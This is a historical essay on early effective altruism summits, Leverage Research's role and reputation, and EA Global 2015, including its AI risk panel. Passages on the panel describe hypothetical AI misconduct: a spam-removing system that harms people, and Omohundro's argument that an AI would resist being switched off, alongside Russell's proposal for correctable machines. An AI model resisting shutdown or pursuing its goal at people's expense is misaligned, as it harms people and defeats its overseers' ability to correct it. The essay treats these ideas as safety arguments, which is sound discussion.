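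According to a speaker biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, Thiel funded the AI research of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Gaensbauer describes him as a major repeat donor to both MIRI and Leverage. So in 2013 and 2014 Thiel was helping to fund both Leverage, the summits' main organiser, and MIRI, the best-known AI risk group among the guests, and he also spoke on stage.

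The evidence is mixed on whether this funding tilted the summits towards AI. Gaensbauer thought Thiel was drawn to the movement mainly by AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want. But in Holly Morgan's report of his 2013 talk, Thiel gave no hint that some technologies might be disastrous, an unlikely answer from a donor who wanted to use the summit to spread alarm about AI. The funding does show that the host and MIRI moved in the same circles, which would have made it easy for MIRI to get a place on the programme.

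According to Gaensbauer, Thiel had stopped donating to MIRI by 2015 because he no longer shared its pessimism about advanced AI. He continued to fund Leverage, as Geoff Anders confirmed in 2021 or 2022.

### Why a psychology group hosted the movement

Leverage, whose early work dates from 2011, was an odd host for a conference about charity because it put much of its effort into studying the mind. GiveWell, by contrast, compared charities, and MIRI did mathematics. The parts of Leverage's work that most effective altruists saw were the summits and its student network, THINK.

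The psychological work centred on Connection Theory, which Anders had devised. Roughly, it held that each person has a set of "intrinsic goods", things they want for their own sake, and that their beliefs and actions fit together as a way of getting all of them. On a theory like this, a man who keeps putting off a job application might be protecting something he wants, such as the respect of his friends, which a rejection would threaten. If someone could find that out and show him that his friends would not care, he would apply.

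If the theory had been right, it would have been extremely useful to altruists. Anders already had high hopes for CFAR's techniques, and a full account of why people act as they do might be far more useful. But effective altruists had criticised the theory early on, and in 2019 some were still asking whether Leverage had answered the criticisms, whether it would ever produce the further evidence it had promised, and whether it still believed the theory. One sceptic who looked into Leverage's psychological research in December 2021 thought the probable reason it had published so little was that it had not made discoveries as large as it described. The sceptic and Anders later made a bet about it.

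Leverage ruled out profit as a motive for the summits. It most likely ran them because Anders thought a larger and better-trained movement would do more good, which fits both his remarks about CFAR and his work on THINK. But the summits also brought Leverage into contact with donors and with dozens of able, idealistic people, some of whom were looking for a job. *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*, an unfriendly account, alleges that Leverage later sent staff to effective altruism organisations with lists of particular people to recruit. The allegation does not concern the events of 2013 and 2014, but hosting a week-long retreat would have been a good way to meet potential recruits. Recruiting was compatible with wanting to strengthen the movement, and many organisations in it ran events partly to find staff.

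### The handover to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Somebody commented under the LessWrong announcement of the 2014 summit that in 2015 the EA Summit "has become EA Global", with events in San Francisco, Oxford and Melbourne, and that readers should apply by 30 May. The commenter gave no reason for the change of organiser and did not mention Leverage or CEA.

The new organiser was EA Outreach, a CEA project. Commenters in *July Open Thread*, a general discussion on the EA Forum in July 2015, said its job was to make sure the movement grew robustly, particularly by organising conferences and coordinating publicity for books. One of them thought EA Outreach and EA Global looked safer than trying to reach thousands of people by untested methods, because Leverage's two summits had succeeded and EA Global could reach even more people. On this reading, CEA took over the event because it had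 worked. The commenter was writing at the time, but was an outsider guessing at CEA's reasoning.

Gaensbauer gave a similar explanation in 2022, describing EA Global as a more formal series that CEA managed as effective altruism grew into a global movement. Linch also remembered the early summits as coming from a time when volunteers did much of the community-building and there was little formal organisation.

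The event's growth is probably the main reason Leverage stopped running it. Leverage had hosted one house party and one weekend conference in its own region, while the 2015 plan called for three conferences on three continents within a month. CEA was already based in Oxford. Its work included promoting books, and a large public event was an obvious way to do that. Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* had come out in April 2015, and William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* appeared on 28 July, three days before the Google conference opened. Leverage had less to gain from such an event, since running conferences took time away from its research.

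There is little evidence from 2015 that CEA wanted to take the movement's main event away from Leverage because it distrusted the group's theories and methods, though later events make this easy to believe. There is also some evidence against it. Leverage reportedly helped to organise the first EA Global conferences, and a year later CEA let people from Leverage largely run one of its own programmes, the Pareto Fellowship. CEA is unlikely to have done that if it had recently pushed them out.

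Not everyone welcomed the change. The commenter who praised the summits had earlier feared that EA Outreach, with its "exclusive conferences", was co-opting effective altruism for elitist or branding purposes, but had since come to think the fear overblown. Another person doubted that a movement needed anyone at the top, since environmentalism had managed without. When somebody said that effective altruism was lucky to have thoughtful and competent leaders, the reply was that cult members say this too, before their leaders turn out to be megalomaniacs. That reply was half a joke, aimed at hierarchy in the movement generally, but within a few years people were seriously using the word "cult" about Leverage.

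### Leverage's later reputation

The Pareto Fellowship of 2016, which trained young people who were new to effective altruism, caused much of the damage. Some participants and applicants found it misleading or harmful, and critics later compared the way it was run to a cult. CEA eventually added the fellowship to its public list of mistakes, admitted that its senior managers had not supervised the programme closely enough, and apologised to the people affected.

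The summit came back in 2018. Gaensbauer remembered Leverage as its only organiser and sponsor, but the EA Newsletter (2018) from that August names Paradigm Academy as the host, "in association with" Charity Science, CEA and Rethink Charity. It describes a small weekend gathering on 10–12 August for people who wanted to improve the movement. Gaensbauer was partly right, because many of Paradigm's staff had previously worked at Leverage. CEA was still willing to be publicly associated with an event run by people connected to Leverage.

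Much of the criticism was about secrecy. According to the hostile account, Leverage kept its website out of the Wayback Machine, the public archive of old web pages, and used several organisations so that it could talk to each donor about whatever interested them. According to the same account, Leverage had long planned to replace the name "Leverage Research" if its reputation became too bad, and it spread negative information about groups that competed with it for talented people. These are one side's allegations, but outsiders could check for the missing web pages, and others noticed the gaps too.

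Leverage's main public reply was a long EA Forum post by Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of CEA who had recently taken a job at Leverage. She described the organisation's work, its connection to Paradigm Academy and the mistakes it had made in its dealings with effective altruists. In the discussion that followed, Leverage's side defended some of the secrecy, arguing that publishing takes time and that not publishing had often been the right decision for a group concentrating on developing its own ideas, even if it made the work hard to explain afterwards. That is a reasonable excuse for not publishing unfinished research, but it is less convincing for a theory that Leverage had already presented to the public and asked people to take seriously.

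*Where are Leverage Research staff now* quotes a notice headed "What's Next – July 2019" from Leverage's website. Readers of the EA Forum wondered whether the organisation was shutting down, but it continued in a different form. By about 2019, it had stopped describing itself as an effective altruism organisation. In *Updates from Leverage Research*, Hesketh-Rowe answered another round of criticism on LessWrong and wrote that Leverage was no longer actively involved in the rationality community. In a draft history, Leverage Research (2023) distinguishes its work from 2011 to 2019 from its current work, which includes research on the early stages of science.

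None of these complaints is about what speakers said at the summits. Most of the speakers who can still be named came from other organisations, and MIRI, GiveWell and CFAR would have made much the same case whoever the host was. If Leverage was using the retreats to find recruits, that would be a fair criticism of Leverage, but it would not explain why people became interested in AI.

Leverage's bad reputation has probably affected the historical record more than it affected the events. Leverage's pages from the period are hard to find. Some effective altruists have also accused CEA of playing down Leverage's part in the movement's early years, and of sometimes doing so dishonestly. Someone more sympathetic to CEA suggested that its staff may have had suspicions about Leverage that they couldn't prove, and feared that crediting it for the summits would sound like a recommendation.

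## Who came to EA Global in 2015, and what was on the programme?

CEA opened the first EA Global conference at Google's Quad Campus on Friday 31 July 2015, and the Melbourne and Oxford conferences followed within the month. In *10 years of EA Global* (2025), CEA described the series as an experiment in bringing together a young community that had existed mainly online.

### Why meet, and who got in

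Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, told HuffPost that talking in person had "much higher bandwidth" than talking online. He thought people could more easily share ideas, change their minds, recruit staff and find funders face to face. William MacAskill said one reason for meeting in several countries was that effective altruists' ideas varied from place to place. For example, interest in animal rights had spread from Switzerland, and interest in rationality and global catastrophic risk had spread from the Bay Area. He hoped the conferences would help these groups coordinate and share people and money.

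Cat Lavigne, who also helped organise the Google conference, described its purpose more grandly, telling the audience that everyone in the room was trying "to figure out how to save the world". The quotation comes from NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), a repost of the opening of a critical Vox article.

Over 800 people applied to the Google conference and over 400 attended. The organisers looked for traits such as critical thinking, but about one applicant in two ended up there, so the selection was not very severe. The ratio was similar a year later, when CEA received 2,152 applications for a conference of about 1,000, according to Labenz (2016), in *Review of EA Global 2016*. (Neither ratio is an exact admission rate, since some of the people whom CEA accepted presumably didn't come.)

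The cost may have kept fewer people away than in 2014. Two weeks before the Google conference, Alterman (2015) wrote in *New EA Global* that CEA had cut the price by $200 from the previous year and was offering extensive financial aid. The full price in 2014 was $600, so a ticket probably cost about $400. Alterman was advertising the Oxford conference, though, and the price in California may have been different.

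The organisers chose equal numbers of long-standing members at the core of the movement, people with a looser connection to it, and people who were new or just curious. With 400 guests, that would have meant roughly 130 of each. About 20% of the guests, or some 80 people, came from outside the United States. Because the organisers set the share of newcomers, it reflects whom they wanted to reach and is weak evidence of how fast the movement was growing.

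### What was on at Google besides AI

The AI events, a panel with Elon Musk and a keynote by Nick Bostrom, attracted the most attention. There were also talks on global poverty, animal advocacy, policy change and how to choose between causes. Other sessions included workshops on careers, question-and-answer sessions on living as an effective altruist, and panels on running local chapters. Charities and charity evaluators gave "ignite talks", very short presentations with slides that advance on a timer. MacAskill opened the conference with an introduction to effective altruism and its history, which would have suited the third of the audience who were new to it.

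Jacquelline Fuller, the director of Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, began her keynote with "Good morning, this is my tribe." She spoke about using data to make giving more effective, and one of her examples was the cash charity GiveDirectly. Thatched roofs are a sign of poverty and show up in satellite pictures, so GiveDirectly could use Google Earth technology to look for poor households. Fuller said this had helped to get 90 cents of every dollar to the poor.

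Her other example was charity: water, which pays for wells. A well does no good if it breaks down a year later and nobody notices, so Google.org helped the charity develop remote sensors that reported which wells were working. Google.org could then direct more money and attention to the partners whose wells were most reliable.

Both examples fit effective altruism's enthusiasm for measurement, but they only measure whether a programme delivers what it promises. That wouldn't help a donor choose between programmes or causes. Even if 90 cents of every dollar reaches a poor family, bed nets may help the family more than cash does, and poverty may not be the best cause to work on.

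In his closing keynote, MacAskill said that effective altruism could make "huge progress" on some of the world's biggest and most neglected problems. As an example of turning ideas into action, he described Toby Ord, who was giving away 60% of his salary when they met.

The HuffPost contributor, who was otherwise enchanted by the weekend, was not sure about the "huge progress". She pointed out that the movement had sent $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014, while individual Americans gave $250 billion to charity that year, about 9,000 times as much. She also noticed that some wealthy people, including Peter Thiel, were funding causes that most effective altruists ignored. Thiel, who had spoken at both of Leverage's summits, thought research on ageing was a high priority. At dinner she sat with a life-extension researcher who took 150 pills a day and called anti-ageing "perhaps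 the most altruistic cause".

### The argument for animals

Animal Charity Evaluators thought that both the speakers and the guests represented animal advocacy well. Its post encouraged animal advocates to watch the Oxford conference, so the writer had a reason to be positive, but the post also reported some awkward criticism. The writer found the discussions unusual because attendees at the Google conference wanted to argue about whether animals should come first, whereas animal advocates normally agree on that and discuss what to do.

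Some speakers made that case by looking to the far future, as people worried about AI did. Jeff Sebo argued that if future animals matter about as much as those alive today, they might well be the top priority, because they will probably outnumber humans by several orders of magnitude. There would be even more of them if humans made other planets habitable, since an ecosystem of only plants would need a lot of help from robots.

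Andrew Critch, who had taught the session on evidence in Oakland in 2013, argued that people who care about animals should also want to prevent human extinction. If humans died out, wild animals could go on suffering for about four billion more years. Humans are the only species likely to want to help them, and another such species probably won't evolve.

This was a clever way to interest animal advocates in existential risk, but it assumes that the surviving humans would reduce wild animal suffering. If they filled other planets with wildlife, as in Sebo's example, they could increase it enormously. A reader of Muehlhauser's 2013 post had the same worry about settling space.

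Nick Cooney, who was concerned with the present, said that persuading companies to treat animals better cost only 2 cents per animal spared, and that the cost would fall as campaigners reused their techniques on other companies. People repeated the figure all weekend, usually in disbelief. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated the cost at 21 cents.

The two estimates measured different things, as Allison Smith explained in a comment under the post. Cooney's 2 cents paid to spare a hen the extra suffering of a battery cage, but the hen would still suffer in other ways and die early. The 21 cents paid to spare an animal a whole life on an industrial farm, usually because fewer people ate meat and so farmers bred fewer animals. Cooney's campaigns were therefore cheaper partly because they did less for each animal.

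Several guests also complained that advocates had too little evidence about which methods worked. Animal Charity Evaluators agreed that this was a serious criticism. AI researchers had long faced the same complaint.

### What people gained, and what annoyed them

Many guests skipped talks to continue their conversations, so the programme only partly shows how they spent the weekend. Rune Kvist, an Oxford student, had discovered effective altruism a month earlier and wanted to start something of his own. He found people generous with advice and criticism. Angelica Carrilo, from Peru, was giving away 10% of her income and working with three others on a Spanish-language website about effective altruism. She wanted to make connections and see what she could copy in Latin America.

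People who couldn't attend could watch selected talks on a livestream, which MIRI advertised on the third day. Some watched in groups at local events called EAGx. One viewer remembered that speakers invited audience members onto the stage to say anything important, and that an employee of the technology company Quixey used his turn to announce that it was hiring.

Joey Savoie had considered himself an effective altruist since 2011 and gave away everything he earned above $10,000 a year. He had come partly to find staff for Charity Science, which raised money for charities that GiveWell recommended. The number of newcomers surprised him. He thought the conference was valuable for them but would have liked more people who were already committed, and he suggested holding "introductory and more advanced" events.

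Leverage had come close to this in 2014 by holding a separate retreat and summit. CEA chose to mix beginners and experienced people, which helped beginners like Kvist, who could hardly have got as much advice from other beginners. But experienced people had to spend some of their weekend explaining things they already knew, and Savoie's complaint suggests that they minded.

Savoie came to recruit, and Charity Science hired at least one person as a result of the conference, according to a commenter in *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet?*, an EA Forum discussion from October 2015. The commenter had friends who worked at Charity Science.

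The same commenter criticised the Google conference, though not the other two, and said "subpar execution" had wasted some of the community's enthusiasm. The worst mistake was probably the food. Until the day before the conference, the organisers had promised it would be vegan, but the food included some meat. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that a third of effective altruists were vegetarian or vegan. The conference also fell on the same weekend as an annual animal rights conference, although the commenter wasn't sure which date was set first.

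Some animal advocates concluded that the movement only paid lip service to their cause. The commenter had heard rumours that a few newer advocates left, which is weak evidence that any did. The complaint is compatible with Animal Charity Evaluators' positive report, because the conference could give animals a good place in the talks and still serve meat at lunch. In 2016 CEA served only vegetarian and vegan food.

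A volunteer gave a gentler picture of the organisation in *Why I became an effective altruist*. The work involved timing talks, directing crowds, moving heavy objects and dealing with "various minor emergencies".

Amy Labenz, who started working on EA Global in 2016, reviewed some of the problems in that year's report. She called the Google venue "sprawling" and said that CEA had since improved how it looked for speakers from under-represented groups, though not enough. She also wrote that Musk had only taken part in an AI "side event", but that the team had featured him so heavily in some of its marketing that people saw him as the face of the conference. As a result, they thought it was mainly about technology and AI risk, which the organisers had not intended.

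HuffPost called the same panel "the centerpiece event". Both descriptions may be accurate, since organisers can plan something as an extra and then advertise it as the main attraction. Labenz's account is more believable because she blamed CEA's own marketing, although she was not on the 2015 team and CEA had an interest in playing down the AI panel after the bad press. Members had also told CEA that its earlier events focused too much on particular causes, and in 2016 CEA made intellectual modesty and scepticism part of the conference's goals.

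### Melbourne

Before either event took place, HuffPost expected about 100 people in Melbourne and 300 in Oxford. Ten years later, one person who went to Melbourne remembered it as "small, simple", and said the catering was carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus. This attendee knew nobody on arrival but later worked with many of the people in the conference photograph and became close friends with some.

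Philosophy was prominent in Melbourne. Peter Singer spoke about how to make philanthropy more effective, and he joined Hilary Greaves, Justin Oakley and David Pearce on a panel about the movement's philosophical side. Greaves also gave a talk on choosing between causes. *Repugnant Interventions* (Greaves, 2015) probably alludes to the "repugnant conclusion", a well-known problem about the value of adding people to the world. On some theories, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives, simply because it is so much larger. Anyone who counts trillions of future lives in favour of preventing extinction has to deal with this problem.

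The programme also covered existential risk. Niel Bowerman, assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about the "astronomical stakes" for humanity and discussed pandemics and superintelligence as possible threats. Bowerman was a physicist who had advised the president of the Maldives on climate science, so LessWrong was not his only route to the subject. Superintelligence probably sounded less strange alongside pandemics, a danger everyone already understood.

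Bowerman gave another talk on how to set priorities, first by choosing a cause area, then by choosing an intervention within it, and finally by finding organisations that carry it out. People who start with a charity they like have in effect made the first two choices without noticing.

### Oxford

The fullest account of the Oxford conference, the last of the three, is Giving What We Can's *EA Global Oxford* (2015), an enthusiastic blog post by an events coordinator. Michelle Hutchinson, who ran Giving What We Can, opened the conference by saying she thought everyone there wanted to help people, to help more people rather than fewer, and to include anyone, anywhere.

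Ord pointed out that although antiretroviral drugs are effective against HIV/AIDS, promoting condoms prevents many times more deaths from the disease. A donor who wants to save lives, whatever the disease, can save many more still by fighting malaria. Kate Grant also spoke about her charity's work for poor women in Africa and Asia, according to Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University*.

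Much of what the blogger valued was about thinking and acting better. CFAR taught people to look for biases in their own thinking and to argue for a view they opposed, which was useful practice for a movement that disagreed about causes. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely, speaking about self-control, recommended making a pact with someone. The blogger made one with another guest, promising to contact someone experienced at an effective charity.

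A "Hamming session" was more confrontational. It was named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask colleagues why they weren't working on the most important problems in their fields. Participants named the most valuable thing they could do, then had to explain why they weren't doing it. They listed the obstacles, worked in pairs on ways round them, and left with a plan for the next few months.

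The blogger compared the conference to a group interview because so many people were hiring, but said the candidates shared tips and contacts instead of competing. The audience was mostly white, male, white-collar and aged between 18 and 30. Attendees discussed this openly, and some asked whether it made them too optimistic about their chances in politics or start-ups.

AI seems to have been less prominent in Oxford than in California, but the evidence is thin. Alterman's notice named only two speakers, Ariely and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn was one of the best-known donors concerned about AI risk, and the *Effective Altruism Global* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a keynote he gave at the 2013 summit. The blogger didn't mention him or any session on AI, but was writing for an organisation that promoted giving to the poor and may have chosen other sessions. The closest the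 post comes to AI is a conversation about politics and "the latest developments in computer science", which probably made the blogger miss the last train.

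## What was said about AI at the Google conference?

On Saturday 1 August 2015, Elon Musk joined Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares on stage at Google's campus to discuss superintelligence. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Soares had written on the EA Forum in June that he had just taken over as head of MIRI. Daniel Dewey, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, moderated the discussion.

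No recording of the panel seems to have survived. *EA Global Videos* (2015), a November index of the conference talks, marks the video as missing. Someone who asked for it in *The Effective Altruism Newsletter and Open Thread 12 October* got no link. People in the audience wrote down a few remarks, but the rest of the argument has to come from what the speakers were saying elsewhere at the time.

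### Why the panel was possible in 2015

At the 2014 summit, the case for worrying about AI had come largely from MIRI's staff. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, brought that case to a much larger audience. Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe if people did not manage their development well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The book became a *New York Times* best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

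Later in 2014, Musk told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". He said that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is always sure he can control the demon. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* reported the remark.

The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce large risks from new technologies, then brought people worried about AI together with people building it. They met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept journalists out and forbade anyone to share a talk without the speaker's permission, so that people could be candid. The organising committee included three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company, and Google's director of research.

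All five people on the Google stage had been at the San Juan conference. Russell spoke there on the long-term future of intelligence, Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Soares and Dewey appear in the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Toby Ord also attended, as did Geoff Anders, whose organisation had run the earlier summits.

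In the same month, Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund outside researchers working on keeping AI safe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so the gift equaled about five years of their combined budgets. By August, the Future of Life Institute (2015) had chosen 37 teams to share $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an offshoot of GiveWell.

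By early April, Bill Gates had said that he shared Musk's concerns and had asked of those who dismissed them, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Tegmark (2015) reported this with evident delight in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, because Gates had also praised the institute's research programme.

These events together allowed CEA to put a celebrity, a best-selling author and a leading computer scientist on one stage to discuss a subject that had until recently interested mainly LessWrong readers. CEA also knew the value of having a celebrity. Before applications closed, MIRI's newsletter *Grants and fundraisers* announced Musk as the keynote speaker.

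The four panellists had professional and financial ties, though, and Musk was paying for some of the others' work. *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* (Krakovna, 2015) lists Russell as a board member of the Future of Life Institute and a recipient of one of its grants. MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports that two of the grants went to projects involving MIRI researchers and that Russell had just become a MIRI adviser. These ties don't make the panellists wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

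A month earlier, Russell and Soares had debated in Washington under the title "Are Superintelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?", alongside two other AI researchers and the president of the host think tank. The Google panel included no known sceptic. CEA could have found one close by. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind founder who had been on the Puerto Rico committee, called talk of existential risk "a real distraction". According to Business Insider's *Google*, he said that developers build AI with limits and controls, and he showed slides of natural disasters, which he presented as a more urgent worry.

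### Bostrom's keynote

Bostrom also gave a keynote, "Astronomical Stakes", probably shortly before the panel. The video index lists only Jacquelline Fuller's talk on philanthropy between them, and *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a CEA reply to criticism of the conference, says Fuller spoke just before the panel.

Bostrom's central claim was that effective altruists should make reducing existential risk their overriding priority, because the future could contain far more happiness than the present. The one-line summary from EA Global (2015), in *Nick Bostrom*, instead describes a talk about the cost of delaying new technology. Both subjects belong to an argument he had made in his 2003 paper. If people could one day fill other planets with good lives, every year of delay wastes an enormous opportunity. But the future could last so long that a delay loses only a tiny fraction of it, while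 extinction loses everything, so getting there safely matters much more than getting there soon. By the same reasoning, it would be worth waiting a long time for a superintelligence in order to build it properly.

*Astronomical stakes* (Bostrom, 2015) also took up some objections, according to an abstract that an AI system wrote. One, from infinite ethics, is that if the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite happiness and suffering, and it is then unclear how anything people do could improve the total. Another is that we may be living in a computer simulation. Whoever runs it could end it long before our descendants settled other planets, and the vast future on which the argument depends would never exist.

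According to the abstract, Bostrom also suggested that handing out bed nets could be a very effective way of reducing existential risk. The abstract is machine-written and may have turned a passing hypothetical into a claim. Even so, someone can accept that existential risk comes first and still not know whether to fund AI research, because healthier and richer societies might be better at avoiding disasters of every kind. Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano had made a similar argument by 2013. Before funding MIRI, a donor persuaded by Bostrom's keynote also had to believe that AI was among the largest risks and that somebody could do something about it now. The panel dealt with those questions.

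### What the panellists said

The panel's announced theme was how effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI fit together. Beforehand, the moderator asked EA Forum members for questions in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question*. No record shows which questions the panel answered, but they are a good guide to what the audience wanted to know.

Many of the questions were practical. One person asked what careers were open to people who were bad at mathematics. Another asked whether AI safety needed money or researchers more, and so whether someone with technical ability should donate to MIRI or try to work there. Somebody suggested applying to MIRI and telling it how much you would donate if it rejected you. Others asked whether governments should start coordinating, and why there was so little discussion of regulating, delaying or stopping AI development. One wondered whether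 Musk could slow progress in computer hardware by hiring chip researchers to work on batteries and rockets, but pointed out that this would raise wages for chip research and attract more students.

Musk made the boldest recorded claim. HuffPost quoted him as calling AI "the biggest [existential] risk that I can see today by a fairly significant margin"; the contributor added the bracketed word. Less than a year earlier, at MIT, he had only guessed that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat, so he had become more confident. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't compare AI with nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which a listener would need to judge the ranking.

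He also complained that AI researchers were all racing to create superintelligence "without wondering what's going to happen if they succeed". This was unfair to Russell, who was on stage with him and had studied the question for thirteen years, and to the researchers who had gone to Puerto Rico. But it was closer to the truth about where the effort went. MIRI had estimated in 2014 that fewer than five people in the world worked full time on Friendly AI.

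When the panel discussed how likely people were to make a difference to AI risk, Bostrom chose "low" from the options "low", "medium" and "high". Some listeners, including a reporter, thought he meant that the danger itself was remote. When a MIRI writer asked him about it afterwards, he explained that he had meant the chance that any particular member of the audience would save the world from an AI catastrophe. According to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), he compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign, where one volunteer almost never decides the election but the volunteers together might.

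The comparison explains how one person's small chance of making a difference can be worth taking, but it slightly overstates the case for AI research. A campaign volunteer knows which candidate they are helping and roughly how campaigns win votes, while in 2015 nobody could be nearly as sure which research would make a superintelligence safer.

Nobody seems to have recorded what Soares said. His organisation, MIRI, held that an AI catastrophe was likely if the field carried on as it was, and much less likely if researchers worked on safety as well as capabilities. MIRI compared its work to saving part of each month's pay for a child's education, where no single payment decides the outcome. Soares and Bostrom could therefore agree about how little one person could do. Musk's quoted remarks were about the size and speed of the danger.

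Russell spoke last. He said that just as doctors practise medicine to heal patients, AI research should by its nature mean "building intelligent systems that benefit the human race", and not "building smart machines". As he had written elsewhere, the mainstream goal in AI had been to make machines better at reaching decisions, "irrespective of the utility function chosen", meaning whatever the machine was trying to achieve. He wanted all AI researchers to treat what the machine was trying to achieve as part of their work, rather than leave it to a specialty within the field.

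### The worry they shared

Musk had given an example of the problem in 2014, and it got a laugh. In it, a machine built to get rid of spam concludes that "the best way of getting rid of spam is getting rid of humans".

The joke leaves out some steps. A machine whose only goal is to minimise spam will choose whatever action leaves the least spam. Its makers didn't tell it that people sometimes want to hear from strangers, or that they want to stay alive, because these things seemed too obvious to mention. In an ordinary spam filter the omission hardly matters, because the filter can only move messages into a folder, and at worst someone misses an invitation. If a system with the same goal controlled the whole network, it could cut off everyone it didn't recognise. If it could also act in the physical world, it could kill the senders. The goal is equally incomplete in each case, but the harm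 gets worse because a more capable system has more options, including some that greatly reduce spam while destroying something the goal left out.

Steve Omohundro's argument about AI "drives" suggests that the machine would resist being switched off, because it couldn't remove any spam while it was off.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, was not convinced. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that LeCun told a symposium that December he could think of no reason to build a preservation instinct into a machine. This doesn't answer Omohundro, who thought the behaviour would appear without anyone building it in. LeCun's objection would be stronger if advanced AI did not make long-range plans to reach a goal, or if its makers could reliably rule out the dangerous plans. No system in 2015 was capable enough to test this.

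Speed matters too, because people can correct a bad goal if they notice it while the machine is still weak. The spam example leaves open how much time they would have. Musk thought AI was advancing "much faster than people realized". One person who submitted a question doubted that progress would suddenly speed up once a machine was as clever as the world's AI researchers, since those researchers had not produced an explosion of progress themselves. It was a good question, but one possible answer is that people could copy such a machine thousands of times or run it faster, which they can't do with researchers.

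Many researchers thought there was plenty of time. At the December symposium, Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. He was still glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had spent the year trying to persuade researchers to think about safety early. She concluded that by the end of 2015 most researchers accepted that it was better to do so sooner than later, though many still weren't worried.

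### Russell's proposal

Russell wanted machines to learn what people value by watching what they do, so that people wouldn't have to write down a goal and risk leaving something out.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what earns points, and the machine learns to earn a lot of them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine instead watches someone's behaviour and works out what they are trying to achieve. *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, an EA Forum post from that August, reports that Russell had argued in a "recent talk" for putting more effort into this method and less into fine-tuning deep neural networks. The talk may not have been at the Google conference, whose programme lists him only on the panel.

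Slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) posted from a later talk set out the plan more fully. The machine's only objective is to realise human values as far as possible. At first it is uncertain what those values are, and human behaviour is its best source of information about them. In an example from the institute, a robot that watches a woman's morning routine should learn that coffee is important to her and want her to have some, without wanting coffee itself.

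The uncertainty is important because a machine that is certain of its goal has no reason to change course when someone objects. A machine that is uncertain about its goal can learn something about what its owner wants when she reaches for the off switch. A spam remover built this way could also watch how people cross the road and find plenty of evidence that they prefer to stay alive.

The difficulty is that people often don't do what they think best. A machine that watched a smoker trying to give up might infer that he valued cigarettes above his health. One of the institute's grants, worth $227,212, was for Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jessica Taylor of MIRI to develop ways of learning preferences from people who behave irrationally. To do that, a machine needs some idea of how people go wrong, since otherwise it can't tell a mistake from an unusual taste.

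Russell's method also did not address another problem on MIRI's list, which was how a system could keep its goals while rewriting its own code. A smaller grant of $36,750 went to Ramana Kumar of Cambridge and MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, who were studying how software that checks mathematical proofs could reason about itself. This research is relevant because a machine that is about to replace itself with a better version needs some assurance that the new version will still do what it should.

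### Elsewhere on the programme

MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute gave brief updates on their work in the same session as GiveWell and GiveDirectly. Soares also joined a panel on how to make a difference to existential risk, with Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The career questions that people had sent to Dewey would have suited that panel, but its video is also missing.

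Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done more than anyone to bring AI risk to the rationalists, appeared in a session on communicating complex concepts, not on the superintelligence panel. The programme described him as the author of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his popular fan fiction.

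## What did a critical reporter object to, and how was he answered?

Dylan Matthews, a reporter for Vox, went to the Google conference thinking of effective altruists as people who bought bed nets and got hens out of cages. He had already written about members who took highly paid jobs so they could give more to global health charities. His article on the conference came out within ten days. Other outlets soon summarised it, including The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015).

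Much of what he wrote was friendly. In the opening that NextBillion reposted, he credited GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence, said effective altruism had already saved lives, and praised its members for taking factory farming seriously. But he thought the movement was "very white, very male" and full of tech workers, and that its ideas increasingly suited them. It had begun by fighting poverty and was now paying for computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

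He also thought that the case for this research rested on tiny probabilities of vast payoffs, and that the research might bring the danger closer. Checking his impression that AI dominated the event requires the programme and attendance figures, but his other objections can be judged on their arguments.

### The calculation behind the "rounding error"

About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. In a passage that Boing Boing (2015) quoted, Matthews explained that if humanity lasts another 50 million years and current trends hold, the total will be about 3 quadrillion. Those 108 billion would then be 0.0036% of all the people who will ever live.

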